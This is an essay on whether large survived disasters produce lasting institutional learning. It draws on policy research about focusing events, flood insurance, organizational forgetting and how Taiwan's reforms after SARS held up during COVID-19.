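# Whether large survived disasters lead to lasting institutional learning

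## What it means to learn from a disaster, and how to tell whether the learning lasted

Governments often promise after a large disaster that it will not happen again. They hold inquiries, pass laws and set up agencies, and political scientists have spent several decades studying how much of this makes the next disaster less harmful, and for how long. The answer varies considerably by country. Taiwan and Canada both reorganized their public health systems after losing people to SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, Taiwan had a command centre ready to take charge, while Canada ran short of masks.

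A survived disaster is a shock that does great harm, often with many deaths, but leaves the society and its institutions able to reform. Writers who call such a shock "non-fatal" mean that the society survived, even if many of its members died. SARS and COVID-19 were both survived disasters in this sense. SARS killed more than 770 people, and COVID-19 had killed more than 2.3 million when DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues wrote *During Disaster* (2021).

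### How a disaster reaches the agenda, and how it leaves

A disaster can lead to reform only if it gets the attention of people in government, who always have other business. In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws their attention to a problem, though he also applied it to powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, whose work informs most later research on disasters and policy, narrowed the term in 1997. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of harm, concentrates that harm on a place or a community of interest, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Birkland called these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw, and many disasters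 draw little.

COVID-19 fits this definition badly. It built up over weeks, it struck everywhere, and American health officials knew of it at least a week before the general public did. Yet it still dominated the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of emerging diseases in the Congressional Record and the New York Times over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020, and COVID-19 raised both counts far more than SARS, Ebola, avian influenza or swine influenza had. They report almost 70% more congressional entries for each standard deviation increase in cases, though their coefficient of 0.706 would normally mean a doubling in this type of model. Suddenness therefore looks less essential than the definition implies. The definition may emphasize it because scholars had relied mainly on earthquakes, hurricanes and industrial accidents.

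Attention alone does not produce a law. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarizes Kingdon's account, in which three streams run through government more or less independently: problems that compete for notice, solutions that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the party balance, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window is the short period in which somebody can join the three. That person usually brings a solution they already favoured, since attention tends to move on before anyone can design a new one. This went well after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. The spill broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. But a proposal that predates the disaster may fit what went wrong, or it may simply be the one that was available.

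Single events also open windows less often than one might expect. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which windows opened only after experience of a problem had accumulated. *Policy Failure and Policy Learning*, a comparison of three American towns struck by tornadoes between 2007 and 2013, similarly found that the link between failure and learning depended on prior experience with the problem and the capacity to learn.

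*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) explains why windows for reform close, using an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the first, a problem gets little public notice, though it is often at its worst then. In the second, a series of dramatic events alarms the public, who are also confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people realize that a fix would cost a great deal and that part of the problem stems from arrangements that benefit people, often millions of them. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and congestion but which people keep buying. In the fourth, people lose interest because they are discouraged, avoid the subject or get bored, and a newer issue takes over. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

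Downs thought that a surge of interest left something behind. Agencies and programmes created during it "almost always persist", and often have some effect, even on much less money than the problem needs. His essay offered no data for this, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They collected 2,071 changes to the organization of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, counting bodies that were created, abolished or replaced. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where the data allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it, and much of it consisted of replacing existing bodies. A surge of attention therefore does seem to leave something behind, but it is harder to say whether it leaves anything useful, because the federal government was growing for much of that period anyway,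 and a count of agencies does not measure what they could do.

### Change without learning

Birkland separates policy change from policy learning because an agency can last for decades without making anyone safer. Policy change is a new law, body or budget, whether or not it addresses what went wrong. *Review of Lessons of Disaster* (Reiners, 2007) summarizes Birkland's position that learning requires policymakers to take in new information the disaster revealed and deliberately use it to design better policy. Institutional learning is slightly more demanding because it also requires a resulting change in rules or practice that is based on a sound account of the failure and lowers future risk.

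The first American response to COVID-19 shows that a government can pass many laws in response to a disaster without learning much from it. Between March and August 2020 Congress enacted eleven laws on the pandemic, including a $2 trillion relief programme. DeLeo and colleagues reviewed all eleven and found economic stimulus, money for testing and care, and looser rules for existing programmes, but no attempt to change institutions to prevent a similar crisis. Congress did learn in one modest way when it amended the terms of a loan scheme after small businesses complained. Researchers call this instrumental learning, which means adjusting the tools of policy. Social learning, in which people revise their view of what the problem is and what causes it, had not yet happened, though a few months into a pandemic is early to look for it.

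Birkland accepts changes in what members debate, in the content of hearings and reports, and in legislation as evidence that Congress has learned. An analyst has to read these together, because lawmakers under pressure to "do something" can pass a statute without having learned anything. Corbin (2017), in *Lessons Learned after Disaster?*, applied this approach to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Corbin looked in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 for what White House and House of Representatives investigators had said about shelter and housing, and found much of it there. Evacuated families had lost track of one another across scattered shelters, and the Act set up a national system for locating them. The White House investigators had objected that federal aid could cover evacuees' rent but not routinely their security deposits or utility bills,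 and the Act extended aid to both. Corbin concluded that policy learning had occurred.

Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013) is much more critical of the same White House report, using it as the example of an incomplete investigation that states the obvious or covers for officials. The two judgments can both be right, because a match between a report and a statute shows that Congress acted on the report, but not that the investigators identified the causes correctly or that the locating system would work in the next hurricane.

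### Lessons that nobody adopts

The Katrina report is one of several cases in Birkland's essay, which sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns. Governments may legislate at once without real inquiry, as the United States did with the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They may hold a token inquiry. They may adopt reforms that have little to do with an inquiry's findings, as with the Department of Homeland Security, which was created two days before the commission that investigated the attacks. A careful inquiry may lead to no reform because of cost, delay or opposition, and Birkland puts some aviation safety investigations here. In the fifth pattern, the only one that counts as learning, a thorough inquiry is followed by changes that address its findings. The example is NASA, which after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 required much closer inspection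 of heat shields and took steps against the falling foam that could damage a shuttle's wings.

In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) calls reports written without serious investigation "fantasy documents", a phrase borrowed from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who used it for emergency plans. Birkland argues that officials produce them to prove that someone in authority has acted, with little attention to the disaster's real causes. Sincere investigators are also biased towards remedies that suit them, as when engineers call for infrastructure spending, and towards simple explanations that spare the powerful. Some inquiries do work, and Birkland gives only an example or two of each pattern and no count, so how common fantasy documents are remains a matter of judgment.

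Emergency responders describe much the same thing. For *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Donahue and Tuohy (2006) reviewed official reports on large incidents of the previous two decades, then spent a day questioning eleven senior American incident managers, whose experience included the Oklahoma City bombing, the September 11 attacks and Katrina. The same failures recurred across the reports. Confused command, for instance, was reported after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, Oklahoma City in 1995, September 11 and Katrina. When the researchers asked what goes wrong on every incident, several managers immediately named command. The other problems listed were communications, planning, resource management and public relations.

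Donahue and Tuohy break learning into steps. Someone has to identify the lesson, work out what caused the failure, devise a new procedure, get people to practise it, and embed it so that it lasts. The managers saw weaknesses at every step, but the move from practising to embedding seemed especially fragile. Writing the report gives people the feeling of having learned. The new procedure then gets too little rehearsal, nobody tests whether it has taken hold, and under stress crews go back to what they know. An Oklahoma City chief recalled going into the next major incident after the bombing believing the department was ready, then meeting the same problems again. Exercises should reveal such problems, but participants fear embarrassment and officials too often report success. The earlier steps fail for more political reasons. Agencies write separate and sometimes conflicting reports, authors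 strip out detail for fear of blame, and by the time a report appears the money and political interest have often gone.

Some institutions change quickly after a disaster. Within eighteen months of the 1999 Columbine High School shooting, every SWAT team in the country had changed its procedure for an active gunman. One study attributes the speed to frightened parents in every community, a police department that admitted its mistake, and a law enforcement network that sent the new protocol to everyone. By contrast, it took five years and many firefighters' deaths for fire services to establish rapid intervention teams, although many in the field already knew they were necessary.

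Eleven managers is a small group, and Donahue and Tuohy did not code the reports formally. They also grant that any big disaster strains command and communications, and that responders are bound to notice trouble there. The reports would therefore repeat some of the same problems even if agencies were steadily improving. Finding out whether they are improving requires evidence from outside the reports of what the agencies can still do.

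### Four tests of durability

Four tests help show whether the learning lasted: whether the rules remain in force, whether the money and staff remain, whether people still exercise the capability, and whether the system performs better in the next shock.

Suppose a river floods a small town and the council buys four large pumps. It passes an ordinance requiring the town to keep them working, hires two mechanics, and has them run the pumps at full load every autumn. Ten years later the ordinance still stands, and a visitor who read only the town's rules would conclude that it had learned from the flood. But one mechanic retired in the sixth year and the council never filled the post. The autumn test became a check that the engines start, and later just a signature on a form. Nobody ever decided to give up flood protection, but when the river rises again, only two of the pumps work and the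 water reaches the same streets.

Performance in the next shock matters most to the residents, but it is also the hardest of the four to judge. A second flood may be so much larger than the first that even well-kept pumps cannot hold it, or so much smaller that a neglectful town looks competent. Large shocks are also rare, so it may take decades to find out. Project Impact, a programme that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began in 1997, had this problem. It built local partnerships to limit the damage from future disasters. When an earthquake in 2001 did relatively little harm in Seattle, which took part, supporters credited the programme. But as Birkland points out in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), few disasters had tested it, and its defenders had no firm evidence to offer when the Bush administration ended it in 2001. Rules, budgets and drills can be checked in any year,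 so they are useful early signs, but they don't prove that a town will cope with the next flood.

### Three ways to fail

A town that floods twice may have learned nothing from the first flood, lost what it learned, or learned the wrong lesson. A council that commissions a report but spends its relief money on rebuilding the same houses in the same places, and buys no pumps, has learned nothing. A town that buys pumps but has no mechanic to run them when the next flood comes has suffered decay, the gradual loss of rules, money, staff, stock or skill after attention has moved on. A wrong lesson is a change that fits the details of the last disaster but leaves the society no safer, or less safe, against the next one. For example, a council might pay for pumps by the river by no longer clearing the drains on the far side of town, where a cloudburst then causes the next flood.

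Specialists in American natural hazards policy had long urged mitigation, meaning measures such as building codes and land-use rules that limit damage in advance. Yet from 1988 to mid-1996, federal spending on mitigation under the main grant scheme was less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief, and Birkland judged that the idea had entered the law without changing how officials behaved. Mitigation made some gains in the 1990s, but many later eroded. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), Birkland describes how the end of Project Impact coincided with smaller appropriations for mitigation and higher local contributions, which made it harder for local governments to take part.

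The same article presents the reorganization after September 11 as a wrong lesson. Birkland argues that emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well, and that the attacks gave no reason to restructure emergency management. The federal government restructured it anyway, moving FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security, and its focus on terrorism weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. But the commission that investigated the attacks found problems of command, control and communications at both sites, and expected them to recur in any emergency of similar scale. People can argue for years over whether a reform like this was a mistake, because its rules, staff and drills may all be in good order until a different kind of disaster happens.

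## How quickly the memory of disasters fades

Forgetting is easier to measure than learning the wrong lesson, because researchers can count what people acquire after a disaster and later give up. Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that public interest will fall, but not how quickly. Several later studies estimate the speed by following homeowners, settlers or companies through many shocks. Their estimates range from about three years to about a generation, though some of the best-known figures partly measure something other than memory.

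### Homeowners and settlers

Ordinary American home insurance excludes flood damage, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through the federal government's National Flood Insurance Program. The programme charges nearly the same price before and after a flood, so if sales jump afterwards, it is probably because owners have become more worried.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used flood insurance policies to trace how long worry about floods lasts. The data cover communities across the United States from 1990 to 2007, when 643 large regional floods led to presidential disaster declarations. Gallagher compared policies per person in flooded communities with the level in the year before the flood, allowing for fixed differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. Policies per person rose by 8% in the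 year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above the earlier level. That 9% is a rise in the number of policies, which is much less than nine more insured homes in every hundred. Policies per person then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. A second flood in the same place produced the same spike and decline.

The jump in insurance sales after a flood is a little odd, because most American communities have decades of flood records and one more flood adds little to them. If a town has flooded five times in fifty years, an owner who weighs every year equally puts the yearly risk at 10%. A flood the next year raises that to six in fifty-one, or just under 12%. A second owner, who gives each year 10% less weight than the year after it, is in effect relying on about ten years of experience. The same flood raises this owner's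 estimate from about 10% to 19%, and one dry year then lowers it to 17%. Gallagher tested models of both kinds, and those that fitted the insurance data best gave less weight to older floods.

A town's memory of a flood may also fade because people who remember it move away, even if none of them forget it. Flood insurance take-up fell quickly in growing communities and stayed fairly flat in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers matter, but counties with heavy in-migration did not differ significantly from the rest.

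Flood insurance purchases rise after hurricanes largely because households in high-risk areas must buy it if they accept federal disaster grants. Kousky (2016), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, examined purchases in the Atlantic and Gulf coast states from 2001 to 2010. A hurricane raised them by 7.2% in the following year, and the effect died out by three years after the storm. Once Kousky accounted for the policies that aid recipients had to buy, the rise in voluntary purchases was only 1.5%, so most of the increase came from compliance rather than learning. In Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane*, Kousky suggests that governments could use the interest a disaster creates to impose such requirements with less opposition, though making households keep their policies might be harder.

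Compliance with the aid requirement does not fully explain Gallagher's findings, because the requirement lasts three years and the rise in insurance took nine to disappear. People in counties that had not flooded, and so received no aid, also bought more insurance if they shared a television market with a flooded area. This increase was about a third as large as in flooded communities and lasted six years. *Temporal Dynamics of Social Media Impact on Flood Insurance Take‐Up* (Veigel, 2026) cites similar evidence that households buy 1–5% more flood insurance when a flood hits friends who live far away.

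*Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (Petkov and Ortega, 2024; journal version 2025) separates the two explanations more directly. It compares New York's official flood zone, where the yearly chance of a flood is at least 1%, with the streets just outside it after Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012. Before the storm, owners held about 78 policies per 100 houses in areas mostly inside the zone and about 26 per 100 just outside it. Sandy flooded roughly 30% of the buildings within 250 metres of the zone's edge, and many of their owners may never have expected a flood.

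The rise in insurance inside the zone vanished after three years, when the aid requirement lapsed, but it persisted outside the zone, where purchases were largely voluntary. Petkov and Ortega say it lasted "a decade or more" there, although their insurance data stop in 2021, nine years after the storm. They infer that people outside the zone had learned something new about their risk, while people inside either knew already or could not afford to keep paying. Price may explain part of the difference, since owners outside the zone could get cheap policies that are no longer widely available. Still, this is the best evidence in the insurance studies that direct experience can change behaviour for more than a few years.

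A lapsed insurance policy is imperfect evidence that a household has forgotten the disaster. Kamstra, Zinn and Cook (2026), in *As flood risk grows, underinsurance could become Australia's least visible climate problem*, followed up more than 600 households in flood-prone areas and blame a confusing insurance system more than complacent homeowners for underinsurance.

People's caution about floods can fade after one generation, even when they are choosing where to found a village, a weightier decision than renewing a policy. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 Czech settlements founded over nine centuries, during which seven extreme floods occurred. They measured each settlement's height above the nearest watercourse and compared settlements founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded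 in each 25-year generation after it. People built on higher ground in the first generation after a flood, but by the second they were building about as low as they had before it. Fanta and colleagues suggest that the caution lasted only while witnesses were still alive.

Their data fit that account only in part. The retreat to higher ground was larger in the comparison area than in the Vltava region, where repeated floods were the greater danger. That is hard to explain by flood memory. The share of new settlements inside flood zones also did not differ significantly before and after the floods. Fanta and colleagues acknowledge that founders may have remembered the danger and accepted it, because they needed water every day and a great flood came only once in several generations. Given these problems and the study's 25-year steps, I would not use it to say precisely how long flood memory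 lasts.

### Voters and officials

Public protection might outlast private caution if elected officials had a reason to keep paying for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examined whether voters gave them one in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared changes in the vote for the president's party across the country's 3,141 counties with changes in federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training.

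Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Relief helped the party only when it went directly to individuals, and money for collective purposes such as clearing debris had no detectable effect.

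Preparedness was a good investment. By one estimate, each $1 spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 over time, after allowing for interest and for projects wearing out. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average for the projects that officials chose to fund, so additional projects might return less, but they could return much less and still prevent more damage than they cost.

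The study suggests why an official who inherits a flood-control budget has little electoral reason to defend it, but it does not measure how quickly the memory of a disaster fades.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities wanted more spending on it even if that meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents favoured hypothetical candidates who pursued it. People may not act on what they say in surveys, but Gilens and colleagues also collected ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that these passed as often as other measures. They think voters may not hear about preparedness spending, whereas relief arrives when reporters are already there.

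The two findings are compatible, because voters know what they are deciding in a ballot measure, whereas few people notice a mitigation grant in a federal budget. If this is right, officials who want to preserve a programme have to publicize it in years without a disaster. Gilens and colleagues cite research suggesting that officials may not try, because state legislators wrongly believe that their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

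### Organizations that learn and forget

Organizations might remember disasters better than towns do, because they can write down what they learned, train new staff and assign somebody to check. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, tested this on rocket launches. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary in strategy+business, they reviewed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organizations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures and only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If the rate for failures stayed constant, organizations would lose half of that knowledge in about six years.

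Organizations learned much less from near misses than from disasters. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch, and NASA barely investigated because the mission succeeded. The same kind of foam loss destroyed Columbia a few months later.

The 89% figure needs more caution than it usually gets. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) found a flaw in the standard method, which predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures. They list Madsen and Desai's study among those that use it. When they applied the method to 1,000 simulated attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, the results showed learning even though none could have occurred.

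This happens because each failure starts a new group when attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them. Every attempt in a group therefore succeeds except the last, and a line fitted through the group shows failure becoming more likely as successes accumulate. In the regression, this looks like complacency after success, and the absence of failures at the start of each new group looks like learning from failure. A second statistical problem makes such results look significant close to half the time in the simulated data, when the rate should be 5%.

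Bennett and Snyder then used a different method to study whether liver transplant outcomes improved in the few operations after a failure, and found little evidence that they did. They did not rerun the launch study, and that study's additional controls may reduce the bias. But the estimates of how much organizations learned and how slowly they forget come from the same kind of model, and I wouldn't put much weight on either until someone redoes the analysis.

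In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed a theory from NASA's loss of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, then tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 firms had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, the kind that could lead a firm to withdraw a drug or add a prominent safety warning to its label. After an error, firms applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Over time this caution declined and other goals took priority again, until another error pushed the firms back towards safety.

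This study measures what firms did next, so it should be less affected by the counting problem that Bennett and Snyder describe. But patents and trial articles are indirect signs of attention to safety, and a firm might test less because it has fixed the fault. Haunschild and colleagues attribute the forgetting to staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without a serious error. The last cause is the most troublesome, because a safety programme that works produces such periods. Birkland used NASA's response to Columbia as an example of real learning, but NASA had also been through an inquiry and reforms after Challenger.

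### An illustration: will the protection still be there?

How much it matters that memory fades depends on the time until the next disaster. The following calculation illustrates this with numbers that do not describe any particular hazard.

Suppose that a disaster leads to full protection for L years, after which the protection disappears, and that disasters strike at random, once every T years on average. The chance that L years pass without another disaster is exp(-L/T). The chance that the next one arrives while the protection is still in place is therefore

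1 - exp(-L/T).

If disasters come every 50 years on average and protection lasts nine years, as the rise in flood insurance did in Gallagher's data, there is about a 16% chance that the next disaster comes while the protection is still in place. If protection lasts 30 years, a little longer than the caution of the Czech settlers, the chance is about 45%. Protection would have to last about 35 years to give even odds. If disasters come every ten years on average, nine years of protection gives a chance of about 59%. People have usually let protection against rare disasters lapse before they need it.

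Among other omissions, the model ignores the fact that real protection declines gradually, as insurance take-up did from the second year after a flood. This matters little here. If protection declines at a constant proportional rate and lasts L years on average, the expected share left at the next disaster is L/(L + T), where T is the average number of years between disasters. That share is about 15% when L is nine years and 38% when it is thirty.

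Other omissions matter more. Disasters may cluster, or become more common as the climate or technology changes. Small floods and near misses may renew people's caution between large disasters, although the launch study suggests that organizations often fail to learn from them. The next disaster may also be so different from the last that intact protection does not help, or so large that it overwhelms that protection.

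L is also fixed in the model, although governments can lengthen it. Gallagher suggests insurance contracts that run for several years or renew automatically, so owners would stay insured without deciding again every year. Dutch flood defences have lasted for decades because the Netherlands kept paying to maintain them.

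## SARS and MERS in East Asia and the preparations tested in 2020

Almost seventeen years passed between SARS and COVID-19, nearly twice as long as the rise in flood insurance lasted in Gallagher's data. Yet Taiwan and several of its neighbours still had much of what they had built after earlier outbreaks, and they began using it within days of the new virus appearing. Their record is some of the best evidence that a society can retain what it learns from a disaster. The record is uneven, however, because the preparations suited some parts of COVID-19 much better than others.

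### The outbreak of 2003

SARS emerged in southern China in November 2002, and Chinese officials concealed its extent for months. In February 2003 an infected doctor stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the disease to Singapore, Vietnam and Canada. People with SARS rarely infected anyone before they had symptoms, so health officials could stop it without a vaccine by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. But patients were most infectious when they were very ill, which made hospitals dangerous. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) lists these totals:

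| Place | Probable cases | Deaths | Health workers as a share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 5,327 | 349 | 19% |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 299 | 22% |
| Taiwan | 346 | 37 | 20% |
| Canada | 251 | 43 | 43% |
| Singapore | 238 | 33 | 41% |
| South Korea | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| World | 8,096 | 774 | 21% |

Taiwan's death toll is less certain than it appears in the table. Starting in July 2003, Taiwan removed 325 cases from its count. Laboratory evidence was missing or incomplete for 135 of them, and 101 of those 135 patients had died. This may be why other accounts give death tolls as high as 181.

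### Taiwan's failure in 2003

Taiwan coped with SARS worse than China did, even though it was richer, was an island, and had universal health insurance, and the disease reached it months later. Schwartz (2012) examined why in *Compensating for the ‘Authoritarian Advantage’ in Crisis Response*.

In the first five weeks of its SARS outbreak, Taiwan found 28 probable cases, most of them imported, and none of the patients died. The government boasted of zero deaths, zero community infections and zero exported cases, and hosted an international symposium on SARS on 20 and 21 April. By then a laundry worker at Taipei's Hoping Hospital was infecting more than two dozen patients and staff. The authorities closed the hospital on 24 April with people still inside, and some of the staff escaped through windows and over fences. Eight more hospitals then had outbreaks, which Schwartz attributes to patients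 who had moved there from Hoping. In this second stage, 89% of new cases were contracted in hospitals.

Much of the trouble came from confusion over who was in charge. A central committee reviewed every suspected case, and as numbers rose its decisions took more than twelve days, while patients often waited in general wards. When regional committees took over the reviews, nobody had decided whom they reported to. Rival parties governed Taipei and the country, and local health bureaus could ignore instructions from the central government. Hospitals also had a financial reason to hide cases, because the state paid them by the number of patients they saw and SARS frightened patients away.

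Taiwan's public health system had emphasized prevention since the 1940s and had eliminated malaria. But from the 1980s the government cut budgets for prevention, and newly privatized clinics concentrated on treatment, which paid better. Prevention had therefore been in decline for two decades by the time of the collapse at Hoping.

Schwartz concludes that China had an "authoritarian advantage" because its leaders could centralize decisions, mobilize neighbourhood committees and control the news. Taiwan did have more cases per person, about 15 per million against China's 4. Schwartz also compares the share of patients who died, which was larger in Taiwan, but this is weaker evidence because the ratio depends heavily on which cases each government counted, and Taiwan's was still better than those of Hong Kong, Singapore and Canada. Schwartz also credits China with controlling the disease after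 April 2003 but sets aside the earlier concealment that had helped it spread abroad. However, Schwartz's account of Taiwan's failures does not depend on the comparison with China, and Taiwan's later reforms addressed most of those failures.

### What Taiwan built, and how it used it in 2020

Taiwan's central reform was a chain of command. In 2004 it set up the National Health Command Center, a permanent facility linking central, regional and local authorities. Within it, the government can activate a Central Epidemic Command Center for a particular outbreak. *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) credits the system with a large part in handling swine flu in 2009, H7N9 bird flu in 2013 and dengue fever in 2015. Officials had therefore used it repeatedly before they activated the epidemic centre on 20 January 2020, the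 day before Taiwan confirmed its first COVID-19 case. The health minister took command of all the ministries involved. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (Wang, Ng and Brook, 2020) reports at least 124 separate measures over the next five weeks.

Taiwan also rewrote its Communicable Disease Control Act. An emergency act passed in May 2003 had already let officials seize buildings and equipment and force patients into treatment. The revised law made it clearer who decides. According to *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020), only the health ministry can now declare a public health emergency. On 15 January 2020 Taiwan placed COVID-19 in Category 5, the legal class for emerging infections. Doctors then had to report suspected cases within 24 hours, and officials could confine patients at designated sites.

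Border checks began even earlier, on 31 December 2019, when Taiwanese officials started boarding flights from Wuhan to examine passengers. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the city's pneumonia cases the same day. Lin, Braund and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*, report that airport screening caught the first case, a 55-year-old woman who reported a fever and a cough on arrival from Wuhan and went straight to hospital. The airports' infrared thermometers dated from 2003. Temperature checks suit SARS better than COVID-19, which people can spread for two or three days before they feel ill, so it was important that Taiwan also quarantined travellers who seemed healthy. The checks also had gaps. On 31 January, passengers from the cruise ship Diamond Princess, which later had a large outbreak, went ashore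 near Taipei. The government published a list of 50 places they might have visited, and no infections were detected.

The mask stockpile was smaller than its reputation suggests. On 20 January the government controlled 44 million surgical masks, fewer than two for each of Taiwan's 23 million people. In February it began rationing masks at two per person per week, a rate at which the stock would have lasted about a week. The stockpile gave the government time to take other measures. It banned mask exports on 24 January, requisitioned the output of domestic factories and paid for 60 new production lines. Lin, Wu and Wu report that daily output rose from 2.44 million masks on 22 January to 13 million in early March.

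One of the most useful tools in 2020 came from Taiwan's National Health Insurance, which was created in 1995, before SARS. The insurer held near-real-time records on more than 99% of the population. On 27 January 2020 officials linked these records to immigration data in one day, so doctors could see whether a patient had recently been to China. Pharmacies used the insurance cards to ration masks. In February officials searched the records for people with severe respiratory illness who had tested negative for influenza. They retested 113 people and found one with COVID-19, which led them to three infected relatives. SARS had made officials eager to use such data, but a country without such a database could not have done the same in a day.

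The hospital network, by contrast, came directly from the disaster at Hoping. *Taiwan's Experience in Hospital Preparedness and Response for Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Kao, Ko and colleagues, 2017) traces it to twelve hospitals that Taiwan designated for SARS patients in 2003. It grew to between 22 and 25 "responding hospitals" in six regions, each with its own commander. These hospitals must be ready to empty a ward, a floor or a whole building to take infectious patients. Every year, inspectors check their negative-pressure rooms, which keep contaminated air from escaping. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, unannounced inspections found good protective equipment but weaknesses in asking patients where they had travelled. Taiwan had about 1,100 negative-pressure rooms when COVID-19 arrived. It had so few patients in the first months that the network faced little strain, so early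 2020 is a much better test of the command centre and border controls than of the hospitals.

### Taiwan's results, and competing explanations

One model had predicted that Taiwan would import the second-highest number of cases outside China. By 24 February 2020, Taiwan had 30 cases. Wang, Chen and colleagues report only 1,290 infections and 12 deaths before 14 May 2021, when an outbreak that began at a quarantine hotel got out of control. They blame the outbreak on loose isolation rules, too little testing and a lack of vaccination. Even after it, Taiwan had recorded about 27 deaths per million people by the end of June 2021, compared with 1,827 in the United States and 696 in Canada.

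Canada had lost more people to SARS than Taiwan by WHO's count, so the experience alone cannot explain the difference. Lo and Hsieh (2020), in *The “Societalization” of pandemic unpreparedness*, argue that the public debate that followed was decisive. In their account, journalists and citizens treated the hospital failures as a crisis for the whole society and would not leave them to health officials, and this pressure produced the reforms. They offer this as a reply to Schwartz, since such open criticism is harder under an authoritarian government. The explanation is plausible, but their own data are 129 newspaper editorials and columns from the first months of 2020, which show how people remembered SARS. The article relies on earlier accounts for the link between debate and reform after 2003.

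Taiwan also had continuing reasons to stay alert. Lin, Wu and Wu point to its exclusion from the WHO, its closeness to China and its distrust of Chinese information. A Taiwanese official in 2019 could suspect that China might be hiding an outbreak even without remembering SARS. Most societies that survive a disaster have no such continuing reasons for vigilance, so Taiwan's alertness is harder to imitate than its command centre.

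### Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore used Tan Tock Seng Hospital as its SARS hospital in 2003 and later built a 330-bed National Centre for Infectious Diseases beside it, which opened in 2019. It also introduced a colour-coded alert system and enrolled private clinics to see patients with respiratory symptoms during outbreaks. Singapore used all of these in early 2020, and police officers helped to trace contacts. By 1 April it had about 1,000 confirmed cases and three deaths.

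Hong Kong had suffered far more from SARS in proportion to its population. In 2004 it opened a Centre for Health Protection to take charge of disease surveillance and outbreak control. The public's habits may have mattered as much in 2020. Nearly everyone wore a mask within weeks, although masks were scarce and many people queued for hours to buy them. The government closed schools and quarantined arrivals from mainland China. By the end of April, Hong Kong had recorded about 1,040 cases and four deaths among 7.5 million people.

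In both cities, as in Taiwan, officials acted before they knew how dangerous the virus was. In March, Carnegie Endowment (2020) listed the lessons of SARS among three factors that seemed to matter more than whether a country was a democracy. It made this judgment in the first weeks of the pandemic, and both cities later had large outbreaks.

### South Korea's second lesson

South Korea had three SARS cases and no deaths. It created the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) in 2004 but changed its hospitals far less than Taiwan did. This fits the finding that organizations learn less from near misses than from disasters. The government had just avoided a major SARS outbreak, so it had little obvious reason to think its system was weak.

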